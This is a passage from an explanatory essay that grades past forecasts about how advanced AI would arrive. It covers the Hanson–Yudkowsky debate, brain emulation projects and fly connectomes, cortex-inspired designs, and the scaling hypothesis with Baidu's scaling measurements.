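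Goertzel also recalled that in the early years of Yudkowsky's institute, its supporters felt that Yudkowsky himself might produce a breakthrough any day. Goertzel heard many times that Yudkowsky might be the only living person smart enough to make advanced AI safe. By 2015 that feeling had faded, and the institute was hiring young mathematicians to work on the problem together.

### Hanson's case for slow accumulation

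Hanson thought that successful technology rarely comes from a few people with a great idea. His favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart intended his tools to help him build better tools, so if any small group could get far ahead of everyone else, it should have been his. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

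He believed the same about minds and compared them to New York. If someone laid out a better-planned city in the desert, he said, few people would move there, because New York's value comes from all its people and the many specific things they do. He thought a mind is likewise powerful mainly because it contains a great deal of knowledge and skill, which he called content.

Hanson also answered the chimpanzee argument. He said humans pulled ahead because language let them pass on what they had learned, and that this sort of culture does little for a species until there is enough of it. He attributed chimpanzees' failure to hold even simple jobs to their unwillingness to take orders, a trait they share with most animals. If he was right, the change that separated us from chimpanzees let us accumulate knowledge, and an AI that started with none would still have to acquire it.

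Hanson made his best forecast in July 2011, shortly after the Jane Street debate. He wrote that most successes in AI come when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously", and that future superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from content and computing resources. AlexNet, an old method on stronger hardware, won the ImageNet contest the following year. Hanson also credited the combination of many small contributions, which describes AlexNet less well.

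But he did not foresee the method either. In December 2008 he dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematically inspired architecture. Language models come close to that description. He could reply that text is hardly raw data, since it contains its writers' knowledge, and he did say that an AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", which describes training on the internet well. However, the project he admired for collecting this heritage was Cyc, whose staff typed it in by hand.

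The Jane Street audience favoured Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 after it. Hanson wrote that people could probably infer little about him from this, because contrarians usually win such debates.

### How the claims have aged

In a 2023 review, 1a3orn applied a surprise test to the debate one claim at a time. The verdicts below are 1a3orn's, and most of the objections come from readers who commented on them.

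Yudkowsky won the point about Cyc. His test for any supposed AI was to replace all the English names in it with random strings and see what it could still do. He said the chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but nearly everything in Cyc would turn out meaningless. Hanson objected that scrambling a person's words would ruin their conversation too. By 2011, Hanson had conceded that Cyc still didn't learn fast, and that it might have too little content or the wrong kind.

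One reader thought 1a3orn had judged Hanson too leniently. The reader argued that Hanson liked Cyc because he expected intelligence to require many separately engineered skills and facts, so he should have been astonished when a single network learned so many of them from data. The "pure fantasy" remark makes this objection hard to dismiss. It also weakens Hanson's claim to have foreseen the importance of hardware, since he did not say what sort of program the hardware would run.

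**AI before brain emulation.** 1a3orn gave Yudkowsky a small advantage on this question. Hanson, who later wrote a book about a society of emulated brains, thought emulation was slightly more likely to arrive first, while Yudkowsky favoured AI. Both were very unsure about dates. AI has since advanced much further than emulation, but the question is which will reach human level first, so the grade is unresolved.

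**Sharing between systems.** 1a3orn sided with Hanson on this question, but readers disputed the verdict. Yudkowsky argued that two AIs that learned about apples separately would think about them in different languages, even if the same people had built both. Hanson expected AI designs to converge as the technology matured, as car designs had, and sharing to become easier. In Hanson's favour, nearly all leading systems now use one type of neural network, the transformer, so an improvement made for one purpose often helps with others. Developers can also connect a language network to an image network, or merge two related networks by averaging their learned numbers.

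Some readers objected that averaging works only if the networks shared the early part of their training, which rules out most pairs of large language models. Others pointed out that hobbyists were already improving small models by training them on text written by GPT-4. This does pass on ability, but the small model has to relearn everything from examples. Yudkowsky had written in 2013 that giving an AI a large dataset to relearn from would be easier than trading finished thoughts.

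Hanson and Yudkowsky each seem to have been partly right. Hanson was right that designs would converge and that improvements in method would spread between projects. Yudkowsky was largely right that what one AI has learned is hard to transfer to an unrelated one. By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved some way towards Hanson's view, because programmers who shared their code had sped up progress in computer chess, and he called a world of many AIs improving together "not completely unthinkable".

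In 2013 Yudkowsky described two extreme scenarios. In the first, a single project gets far ahead, and he expected there to be a few leading projects that published little of their research. In the second, the whole field advances together, and he expected similar designs and small leads. The industry of 2026 has features of both. The leading companies are few and keep many of their methods secret, but they build similar systems, and the best open-weight models are close behind.

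**Algorithms against compute.** Hanson was right on this question, which 1a3orn thought perhaps the most important of all. By 1a3orn's figure, the compute that developers used for machine-learning training runs doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020, an increase of about 65,000 times. Someone who believed Yudkowsky would not have expected this. Even the more frugal AI companies buy machines that would have been extraordinary in 2008. DeepSeek, the Chinese company famous for its low reported training cost, used about two thousand specialised chips.

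A reader defended Yudkowsky by imagining a time traveller who could bring researchers in 2008 either today's chips or today's research papers. The reader thought the papers would help more, because people who knew what to run would soon buy or build the hardware for it. That may be true, and later measurements do show algorithms improving quickly. But buying or building that much hardware takes a lot of money, so even this argument favours a well-funded builder over a team in a basement.

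Another reader pointed out that a laptop can run a trained language model, so thinking may take little computing power even though training takes a lot. 1a3orn replied that the models that fitted on a laptop were much weaker than the best ones and couldn't go on learning as a person does. Small models have improved a lot since then, so Yudkowsky's guess about the desktop looks less absurd than it did. But that doesn't help the small team, which would still have to pay for the training before it had a model to run.

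1a3orn left the **value of human knowledge** undecided. In 2017 Google's DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky saw this as a victory for his view, since the program had not needed centuries of human expertise. Hanson replied that he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without much knowledge. The broader systems that followed support Hanson's view more, because their developers begin by training them on an enormous amount of human writing.

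### Garfinkel's criticism and the defence

Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reports that in 2001 Yudkowsky apparently expected his own small team to complete a "final stage AI" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute began work on a new programming language, Flare, to help build it. In 2005 Yudkowsky was still telling potential recruits that with a good theory the project would need fewer people, though "those few people will have to be brilliant".

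Garfinkel's examples show that this forecast failed, though they can't show how often Yudkowsky was right, because Garfinkel hand-picked them. Yudkowsky took the forecast seriously enough that he was trying to make it come true.

Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had been too confident in the debate, drawing an extreme conclusion from little more than the size of the genome, the apparent simplicity of the brain, the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and the fact that blind evolution had produced humans. He also suspected that Yudkowsky had been influenced by the AI of his day, which people improved by rewriting its code rather than by training it.

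One possible defence of Yudkowsky is that he was in his early twenties in 2001 and has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. This excuses the date he gave for his own project, but not the 2005 recruitment essay or the debate, which began when he was 29. Garfinkel adds that when Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he mainly regretted overlooking the danger of AI and said little about having overestimated his chances of building it.

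In Yudkowsky's defence, the debate was about AI that doesn't exist yet. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* accepts this up to a point, listing his claims about compute among the "somewhat disputable" examples because events have not strictly refuted them. This defends what he said about the first human-level mind, but not his low opinion of large neural networks, which had produced the most capable AI in the world well before 2026.

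Yudkowsky offered his own defence in a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He agreed that many of the interesting recent results had come from spending huge amounts on compute, but blamed this on the "cognitive limitations" of researchers, implying that cleverer people would have needed less. That may be true, but a forecast about who will build AI has to allow for the limitations of the researchers who actually exist.

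Yudkowsky also later conceded that AI based on deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier in the 2010s than in the picture he had argued to Hanson. He takes this as a sign that the truth was even further from Hanson's view than he had claimed, because a simple design turned out to have very broad abilities. He has a point, since Hanson had expected much more specialised engineering. But the simple design became powerful only when companies trained it on a very large scale, and that scale made small teams uncompetitive. Yudkowsky has since called for international limits on large clusters of AI chips, which would make little sense if hardware hardly mattered.

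### What has failed and what is still open

| Claim | Who made it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's own team will build advanced AI by 2020 | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Miss |
| Large computers running neural networks are an unpromising route to powerful AI | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Miss |
| Hand-entered knowledge like Cyc's will be valuable to serious AI projects | Hanson, 2008 | Miss |
| Designs will converge, and sharing between systems will become easy | Hanson, 2008 | Partial hit |
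| AI advances mainly when cheaper hardware gives old methods more power | Hanson, 2011 | Hit |
| About ten more insights will be enough | Yudkowsky, 2011 | Too vague to grade |
| A desktop computer from 2008 could run a human-level mind | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Unresolved |
| Human-level AI will arrive between 2025 and 2035 | Goertzel, 2015 | Unresolved |
| A small team will build the first AI that can improve itself past everyone else | Yudkowsky, 2011 | Unresolved |

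In 2025 Steven Byrnes, the physicist who expects language models to level off, gave a new defence of the basement argument, shown in the last row. He starts from the human brain, which runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb. Generations of people with such brains invented language, science and technology without a more advanced species to imitate. He argues that language models get most of their ability from imitating what people have already written. If so, there is a powerful way of learning that nobody yet knows how to program. Byrnes expects that once someone works it out, getting from the first impressive results to superhuman AI will take little further work and surprisingly little compute. A small group could then overtake the large companies before most people noticed it.

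The record of the 2010s can't refute this, because Byrnes agrees that large companies lead with the present method. But his argument shares a weakness with Yudkowsky's. The brain shows that an efficient design exists, but evolution needed hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to find it, and the search might take people enormous resources too. The large companies are also searching, with far more researchers and computers than a small team has.

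Even if a small group finds the new method, it may not stay small or independent for long. AlexNet's three builders were about as close as deep learning has come to a small team working in a basement, and Google soon bought their company. For Yudkowsky's picture to come true, the next such group would have to build advanced AI before anyone with more computers could copy its method or buy the group.

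## The view that advanced AI would come from copying the brain

Byrnes treats the human brain as proof that an efficient design for intelligence exists. Other forecasters wanted to use that design directly, though they disagreed about how much of it to copy. Some hoped to reproduce a whole brain in a computer, cell by cell. Jeff Hawkins and Ray Kurzweil hoped to work out how the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns, and then program a computer to learn the same way. DeepMind's founders wanted only ideas from brain research and were willing to drop any biological detail that didn't help.

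Either of these views could be wrong without the other being wrong, because they depend on different advances. Copying a whole brain without a theory of thought requires very good microscopes, whereas programming the cortex's procedure requires knowing what that procedure is.

### Copying without understanding

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a roadmap for the most literal kind of copying. A team would preserve a brain after death, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope. Software would then trace every neuron (nerve cell) from slice to slice, find the synapses where one neuron signals to another, and match each cell to a mathematical model of its type. A computer would run the resulting network and connect it to a robot or a simulated body.

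Copying the brain is attractive because it doesn't require knowing how thinking works. Similarly, a medieval scribe could copy a book in a language he couldn't read, provided he knew the letters. The brain's equivalent of letters is its neurons and synapses, and researchers disagree about how detailed a copy of them must be. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 discussion guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, cites the physicist Richard Jones, who thinks a working copy would have to include individual molecules and is therefore infeasible.

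In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) combined many guesses about computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience. He found a significant chance of brain emulation before 2064, if it is possible at all.

### Why Hanson expected emulations first

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of emulated people, or "ems". Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, lists the three technologies he thought ems would require: fast and cheap computers, fast and cheap brain scanners, and good models of brain cells. He expected all three later this century.

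Hanson thought ems would come before ordinary AI because progress in ordinary AI seemed so slow. He had asked AI experts how far their own subfields had moved towards human ability in twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10%. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years. In *Researcher returns diminish*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he estimated that ems were roughly a century away. Recent demonstrations of AI didn't change his mind, because he remembered earlier ones that had been just as impressive for their time. He later told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century off, and perhaps several.

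Some readers objected that ordinary AI would arrive within hours of the first ems, because a million emulated researchers could work on it at a million times human speed. Hanson replied that the world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries of AI progress correspond to twenty doublings. If ems arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain. An em economy might double every month, which would put ordinary AI ten months away, but ems would think so fast that each month would feel to them like a century or more. He also doubted that extra researchers would help much, since research progress seems to grow with roughly the square root of their number, so a hundred times as many researchers would make only about ten times as much progress.

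The estimate of two to four centuries was wrong. AI now matches or beats skilled people at Go, competition mathematics and much of programming. The experts were guessing how far they were from a goal that nobody could measure, and Hanson assumed that the pace would stay the same. He recognised that better hardware drove part of AI's progress and expected hardware to improve more slowly in the coming decades, but he seems not to have allowed for companies buying far more of it.

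His forecast that ems will come first is still unresolved, but it looks much weaker than it did in 2016.

### Bostrom's ranking

Nick Bostrom ranked the routes differently in *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered AI, emulation, biological enhancement of human brains, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks of people. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, notes that Bostrom defended AI as the most plausible route. Bostrom thought emulation might become possible very roughly around the middle of the century. He was confident it would not succeed within about fifteen years, because several of the necessary technologies didn't exist yet.

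Even if work on brain emulation went quickly, Bostrom expected AI to arrive first. He wrote that September in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for The Conversation, that attempts to copy a brain would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they succeeded. Neuromorphic AI borrows some of the brain's principles without copying any particular brain. Bostrom considered this outcome undesirable because people could build such a system without fully understanding it. Eth, an applied physicist at Yale, raised the same worry in 2017 and called neuromorphic AI messier than AI built from scratch.

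Bostrom's ranking looks good so far, although he was asking about the first superintelligence, and that question remains open. His argument about spillovers is still untested because emulation never advanced quickly enough to test it. The most-cited AI researchers in his survey with Müller had been even less enthusiastic about emulation.

### The Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, had been simulating small pieces of rat cortex since 2005. At a TED conference in Oxford in 2009, he said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years, and he persuaded the European Commission to fund the attempt.

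The European Commission launched Henry Markram's Human Brain Project in 2013. According to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*, the goal was to simulate the entire human brain on a supercomputer by 2023. Markram argued for the project partly on medical grounds, saying that two billion people suffered from mental disorders and that doctors treated them with drugs found largely by trial and error. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* describes the 2013 aims more modestly, as tools and infrastructure for understanding the brain and its diseases. It is therefore fairer to judge Markram by the goal of a full simulation than to judge every participating laboratory by it.

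Neuroscientists soon objected, and in July 2014 more than 150 of them sent the Commission an open letter threatening to boycott the project. Hundreds more signed later. They complained that the project's approach was too narrow, that its leaders had pushed research on cognition out of the core programme, and that its management was not open enough. Many critics also thought nobody yet knew enough about the brain to simulate a whole one. In 2015 a mediation panel accepted much of the criticism, and the project replaced the small committee through which Markram had helped run it.

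The Human Brain Project received €607 million of a promised €1 billion, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American. Its closing report, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, lists 155 participating institutions in 19 countries. When the project ended in September 2023, Helmholtz's *Human Brain Project celebrates successful completion* (2023) listed among the project's main results a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the human brain, computer models of individual patients with epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, a shared research platform called EBRAINS, and more than 160 free digital tools.

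Those are useful, but none is a simulated human brain, so the forecast was wrong. The missing €393 million does little to explain the failure, because two years after the project ended, nobody had a complete wiring map of even a mouse's brain.

### Flies, mice and what a wiring map leaves out

Researchers now have complete wiring maps, or connectomes, of the adult fruit fly brain. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published one of a female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (September 2026) announced a second, covering the 166,700 neurons of a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

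Mapping of mammal brains is much further behind. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain at one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. The largest human piece is less than a millionth of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, though new kinds of microscopy may be cheaper.

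Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single advanced AI chip could do the calculations for a simplified mouse brain in real time, though it has less than a third of the necessary memory.

Turning a map into a working model is the harder problem. A connectome records how many synapses join each pair of neurons. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that it omits how strong each synapse is, how long signals take to cross it, and the electrical properties of each neuron. Recordings from living animals could supply some of this information, but by 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

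One way to cope is to ignore most of the missing detail. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a fly brain in which every neuron followed the same rule: add up the incoming signals and fire on reaching a threshold. They set the strength of each connection with one formula,

strength = c × n

where n is the number of synapses, counted as negative if they suppress activity, and c is a single constant for the entire brain, which they found by trial and error. Even this crude model correctly predicted parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming, so the wiring clearly carries a lot of information about behaviour.

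In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated a simulated fly brain controlling a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulated fly can't form memories because the model has no rules for changing its connections with experience. An emulated person with the same limitation couldn't learn a new job.

Lifelike movement is also weak evidence of a faithful copy. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three colleagues connected the wiring map of a worm to the simulated body of a fly and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a real fly, but Tuthill calls it "biologically meaningless". Mineault makes a similar complaint about the videos that followed the release of the male connectome, writing that "we have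 not uploaded flies". In one, a virtual fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, but the video's creator admitted that the fly had overlearned one track and couldn't play others.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary didn't mention.

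Some of the latest fly research does test the internal workings. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a model that Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia presented in November. His team linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it. When the virtual fly turned left or right, neurons running down from its brain showed activity similar to that in living flies.

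Bostrom expected emulation to give plenty of warning, because researchers would emulate a worm first, then a bee, then a mouse. But he noted that emulations might go from useless to working rather suddenly if good models of neurons were the last requirement to be met. This exception deserves attention because modelling has turned out to be hard, though researchers would also need to do far more scanning of mammal brains before it could apply to people.

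Defenders of emulation can fairly say that few people have tried it, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. More money would surely speed it up, but in the 2010s a half-finished emulation had few customers, unlike the intermediate results that AI companies could sell.

| Forecast | Who made it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can build a human brain within ten years | Markram, 2009 | Miss |
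| A supercomputer will simulate a whole human brain by 2023 | Human Brain Project, 2013 | Miss |
| At past rates, AI needs two to four centuries to match people in a typical subfield | Hanson, 2016 | Miss |
| Emulation will not succeed before about 2029 | Bostrom, 2014 | Unresolved, but nearly certain to come true |
| Emulation has a significant chance of arriving before 2064 | Sandberg, 2014 | Unresolved |
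| Ems will arrive before human-level AI of the ordinary kind | Hanson, 2016 | Unresolved |

### Looking for the cortex's algorithm

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, thought there was no need to copy all those neurons. His 2004 book *On Intelligence* built on the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's observation that the cortex looks much the same everywhere, whether a patch handles sight, hearing or touch. Hawkins concluded that every patch runs the same basic procedure, memorising sequences of patterns and using them to predict what comes next. In 2005 he co-founded the company Numenta to turn this idea into software.

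Unlike ordinary neural networks, Numenta's programs had only about 2% of their units active at a time, as in the cortex, and learned continuously from a stream of data, without a separate training stage. The company used them to spot unusual behaviour in computer servers. Hawkins argued that conventional AI, including the neural networks of the day, would not become truly intelligent because its designers had ignored how the brain works.

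Jeff Hawkins was partly right. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and developers now use one general type of network for words, images and sound, which fits his idea of a single procedure based on prediction. But the procedure did not come from the cortex, and none of the leading systems of 2026 uses Numenta's design. By 2023 Numenta was selling software for running large language models efficiently on ordinary processors.

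Kurzweil gave a more specific plan in *How to Create a Mind* (2012). He proposed that the cortex consists of about 300 million pattern recognisers, each made of roughly 100 neurons and arranged in a hierarchy. The lowest detect the strokes of a letter, higher ones detect letters, and still higher ones detect words. Signals also travel down the hierarchy, so after A, P, P and L, the recogniser for "apple" makes the one for E more likely to respond.

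Kurzweil favoured building this in software with hierarchical hidden Markov models, a statistical method he had used in speech recognition. These models use observed data, such as sounds, to infer the hidden sequence most likely to have produced it, such as words. He wanted to tune them by a process resembling evolution. In a review for *The New Yorker*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objected that Kurzweil had not built a computer model of his theory and compared its behaviour with people's.

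Kurzweil was wrong about the method. During the 2010s, neural networks displaced hidden Markov models even in speech recognition. Kurzweil joined Google at the end of 2012, and by 2018 he was a co-author of *Universal Sentence Encoder*, which describes a language system that uses a transformer in one of its two versions. His separate prediction that a machine would pass as human in a searching conversation by 2029 is still unresolved.

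### Neuroscience as a guide

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had a doctorate in neuroscience. He had studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming memories, and found that they also struggled to imagine new scenes. In a short 2012 article for *Nature*, he recommended studying the brain's algorithms without copying its cells.

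He and three colleagues made the full case in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They argued that studying the brain gives engineers ideas for new methods and can reassure them that an existing method is worth pursuing. If the brain does something similar, they reasoned, the method can probably form part of a generally intelligent system. They did not think AI had to be biologically realistic.

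Their favourite examples included DeepMind's program for playing Atari video games, which stored its past experiences and replayed them during training. They compared this to the way the hippocampus replays recent events during sleep. The comparison is good, but it doesn't prove neuroscience was necessary. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had described the same technique in 1992 as a way for programs to learn more from limited experience.

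The main parts of a leading AI system in 2026 owe very different amounts to brain research.

| Part of the system | Where it came from | Debt to brain research |
|---|---|---|
| Simple connected units | Models of nerve cells from the 1940s and 1950s | Large |
| Learning from reward | Mathematics, and psychologists' studies of how animals learn by trial and error | Moderate |
| Backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each connection | Calculus; researchers still dispute whether brains do anything similar | Small |
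| Attention, which lets a network weigh the relevant parts of its input | Attempts to improve machine translation of long sentences | Small |
| Enormous amounts of text and compute | The internet and the chip industry | None |

Most of what AI borrowed from neuroscience predates AlexNet. The most important new design since then has been the transformer, which DeepMind's own Gemini models use. "Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 Google paper that introduced it, argued for it on the grounds that it translated better and trained faster.

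Hassabis and his colleagues were therefore right about the history of AI. They forecast that a better understanding of the brain "could play a vital role" in building intelligent machines, which is too vague to grade because of the word "could." If they had predicted that new findings about the brain would supply the main advances of the next decade, they would have been wrong.

Since then, AI has helped neuroscience. Neural networks made the fly connectomes possible by tracing most of the neurons. People corrected the mistakes, which still took 33 person-years for the first version of the FlyWire map. Emulating a human brain would probably require a great deal of help from AI, which is another reason to doubt that emulation will come first.

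## The view that larger neural networks would be enough

DeepMind's founders wanted to borrow methods from the brain. Some other researchers thought AI needed little from the brain beyond the simple connected units that neural networks already had. They expected a neural network to become generally capable once it was large enough and trained on enough data.

The fullest statement of this view is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. It starts from the observation that simple learning methods keep improving with more data and compute, both of which were becoming cheaper every year. Gwern argues that a network that keeps improving on varied enough problems will eventually run out of easy tricks and can then reduce its errors only by learning to reason, so people could build a general intelligence without a theory of intelligence. Researchers in the 2010s could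 test the claim about steady improvement, but the idea that general ability would follow was a guess, and Gwern admits that such talk once sounded to him like numerology.

### Slow neurons and the history of chess

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three builders, argued that a big network should at least be able to see and hear as well as people do. A person can recognise an object in about a tenth of a second. Neurons can fire only about ten times in that period, so the brain must recognise the object in roughly ten steps, however many neurons take part in each. A network with ten layers also works in ten steps. Some setting of its connection strengths should therefore do as well as a person, and training on enough examples should find it.

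Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions* reports that Sutskever and the Google engineer Jeff Dean expected large ten-layer networks to match people at any perception task that takes a person a tenth of a second. Sutskever made a stronger claim in a 2014 conference talk, concluding on his last slide that "success is guaranteed" with a very big dataset and a very big network. He recalled the slide ten years later in a talk transcribed in *Pre training Is Dead*.

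Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015* quotes Ilya Sutskever as saying that theory does not guarantee that training will succeed. Training usually did succeed, for reasons researchers still debate. A bigger gap in his argument is that it covered only tasks people can do in a tenth of a second. Proving a theorem takes longer, so the argument gave no reason to think a larger network could do it.

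In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward), argued from history that general methods using more computation eventually outperform programs built on human knowledge. Chess researchers spent years writing human understanding of the game into their programs, but in 1997 a machine that relied mainly on massive search beat the world champion. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, the hidden Markov models that Kurzweil favoured outperformed programs full of knowledge about words and the human vocal tract, and neural networks later replaced those models.

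Sutton thinks researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems because computing doesn't get much cheaper during a single research project. They treat compute as fixed, so adding what they know looks like the only way to improve a system. A few years later, far more compute is available, and a general method that can use it performs better.

Sutton chose his own examples and left out the general methods that got more compute and still failed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply, *A Better Lesson* (2019), within a week. But Sutton's main claim, that general methods able to use more compute beat built-in human knowledge, describes the following seven years well, so it counts as a correct prediction.

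### Baidu's measurements

Andrew Ng (2013), then at Stanford, had already told an audience that algorithms able to grow have a big advantage, but nobody could yet say how big. In December 2017 a team at the Chinese search company Baidu published an answer in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017). The team took some of the best existing networks for translation, text prediction, image labelling and speech recognition. They trained them on random slices of a dataset, each about twice as large as the one before, until the largest slice was hundreds of times the size of the smallest. For each slice they searched for the network size that gave the fewest errors on examples held back from training. The project used about 50 years of graphics-card time.

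In all four fields the errors fell along the same kind of curve,

error = α × m^β

where m is the number of training examples, α is a constant for the task, and β is a negative number that sets how quickly more data helps. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^β, and halving the error takes 2^(−1/β) times as much data. The last two columns of the table apply these formulas to Baidu's exponents.

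| Task | Fitted β | Fall in error when data double | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs (first guess) | −0.309 | 19% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| German-to-English translation | −0.128 | 8% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character of a text | −0.0936 | 6% | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word of a text | −0.0656 | 4% | 39,000 times |

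Scaling helped least with text, the task that later mattered most. From these figures, a reader in 2017 could reasonably have expected more from photographs or speech. But developers could collect thousands of times more text from the internet without paying anyone to label it, because a text already contains the next word that the model is trained to predict, while people have to label photographs and transcribe recordings by hand.

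The study also gave a first idea of the compute involved. The best network size for predicting words grew with roughly the 0.7 power of the amount of data, so ten times as much text needed a network about five times as large. Because each example passes through the whole network, training would take about fifty times as much compute. Hestness and colleagues reached the limits of their computers on the largest datasets.

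The Baidu researchers noted that error cannot keep falling forever as data grows. With very little data a network can only guess, and with enough data it will reach a limit set by errors that nothing can remove, such as those caused by wrong labels. They found no such limit in the real tasks they tested. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) points out that several earlier studies had reported similar curves, and that Baidu's study offered no efficient way to choose the right network for a given amount of data.

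Baidu researchers forecast that larger datasets and networks would keep reducing errors predictably. They were right, and for text the trend continued far beyond the range they had tested. But each of their networks performed only one task, so the results could not show that a network with a low enough error would start performing others.

### Shane Legg's dates and Paul Christiano's odds

At the end of 2009, before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). The average of his estimates was 2028, and he put a 90% chance on a date between 2018 and 2036. A commenter objected that the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum strongly disagreed. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied, adding that he didn't expect cognitive science to help much in building AI. Müller and Bostrom's respondents later ticked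 cognitive science more often than any other approach.

Legg was right that enough compute would exist by 2020, but wrong to expect that it would no longer be an issue, because an AI laboratory had to be able to pay for it. He wrote that computer power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. He noted that a PC with two good graphics cards could do about 10^13 operations a second, and he expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 by 2020. The fastest machine that year was about half as fast as he predicted. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train by Gwern's figure, or about 3 × 10^23 operations. At full speed, that would have taken Legg's PC about a thousand years and the supercomputer he predicted less than four days.

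His guesses about algorithms were also mixed. He thought that within ten years machine learning would produce models of sequences powerful enough to do the job of the brain's cortex. Language models are models of sequences, and the first impressive ones appeared in 2018 and 2019. But none of the methods he listed, such as deep belief networks, led to them, and he relied heavily on neuroscientists' growing understanding of how the brain learns from reward. In 2011 he also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that would learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language. Nobody had built one by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It was a single network that captioned images, chatted, played video games and stacked blocks with a robot arm, but it couldn't process sound.

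Paul Christiano was more cautious than Legg. In November 2016 he gave a better than 10% chance to "prosaic" AGI, a system that can match human behaviour without anyone having discovered anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He wrote that one lesson of the previous thirty years was that learning algorithms with plenty of compute and data do surprisingly well compared with approaches that require understanding how to think. If prosaic AGI was possible, he thought there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within ten to twenty years. He argued that safety researchers had no reason to wait, because they could already write down what such a system might look like. Both forecasts remain unresolved.

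Synced (2018) reports that Sutskever, by then at OpenAI, told a conference that near-term AGI "should be taken as a serious possibility". He did not say how soon or how likely he thought it was, so the prediction is too vague to grade.

### Games first, text later

Many of these people expected the breakthrough to come from games and simulations. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a 2009 talk in which Legg discussed a program that had taught itself noughts and crosses and a simple form of Pac-Man. When asked in 2011 for a sign that human-level AI was less than five years away, he suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw input and transfer what it learned between them. OpenAI was also interested in games and simulations. Sutskever called his 2018 lecture at MIT *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*. In *OpenAI and the path toward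 safe AGI* (2018), co-founder Greg Brockman listed the company's recent successes, starting with a robot hand and the battle game Dota 2 and ending with language.

Games were a sensible choice because they have scores, a computer can play them millions of times, and a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of the right strength. But a program that has mastered Dota 2 has learned little that is useful elsewhere, and no game covers the range of subjects people write about.

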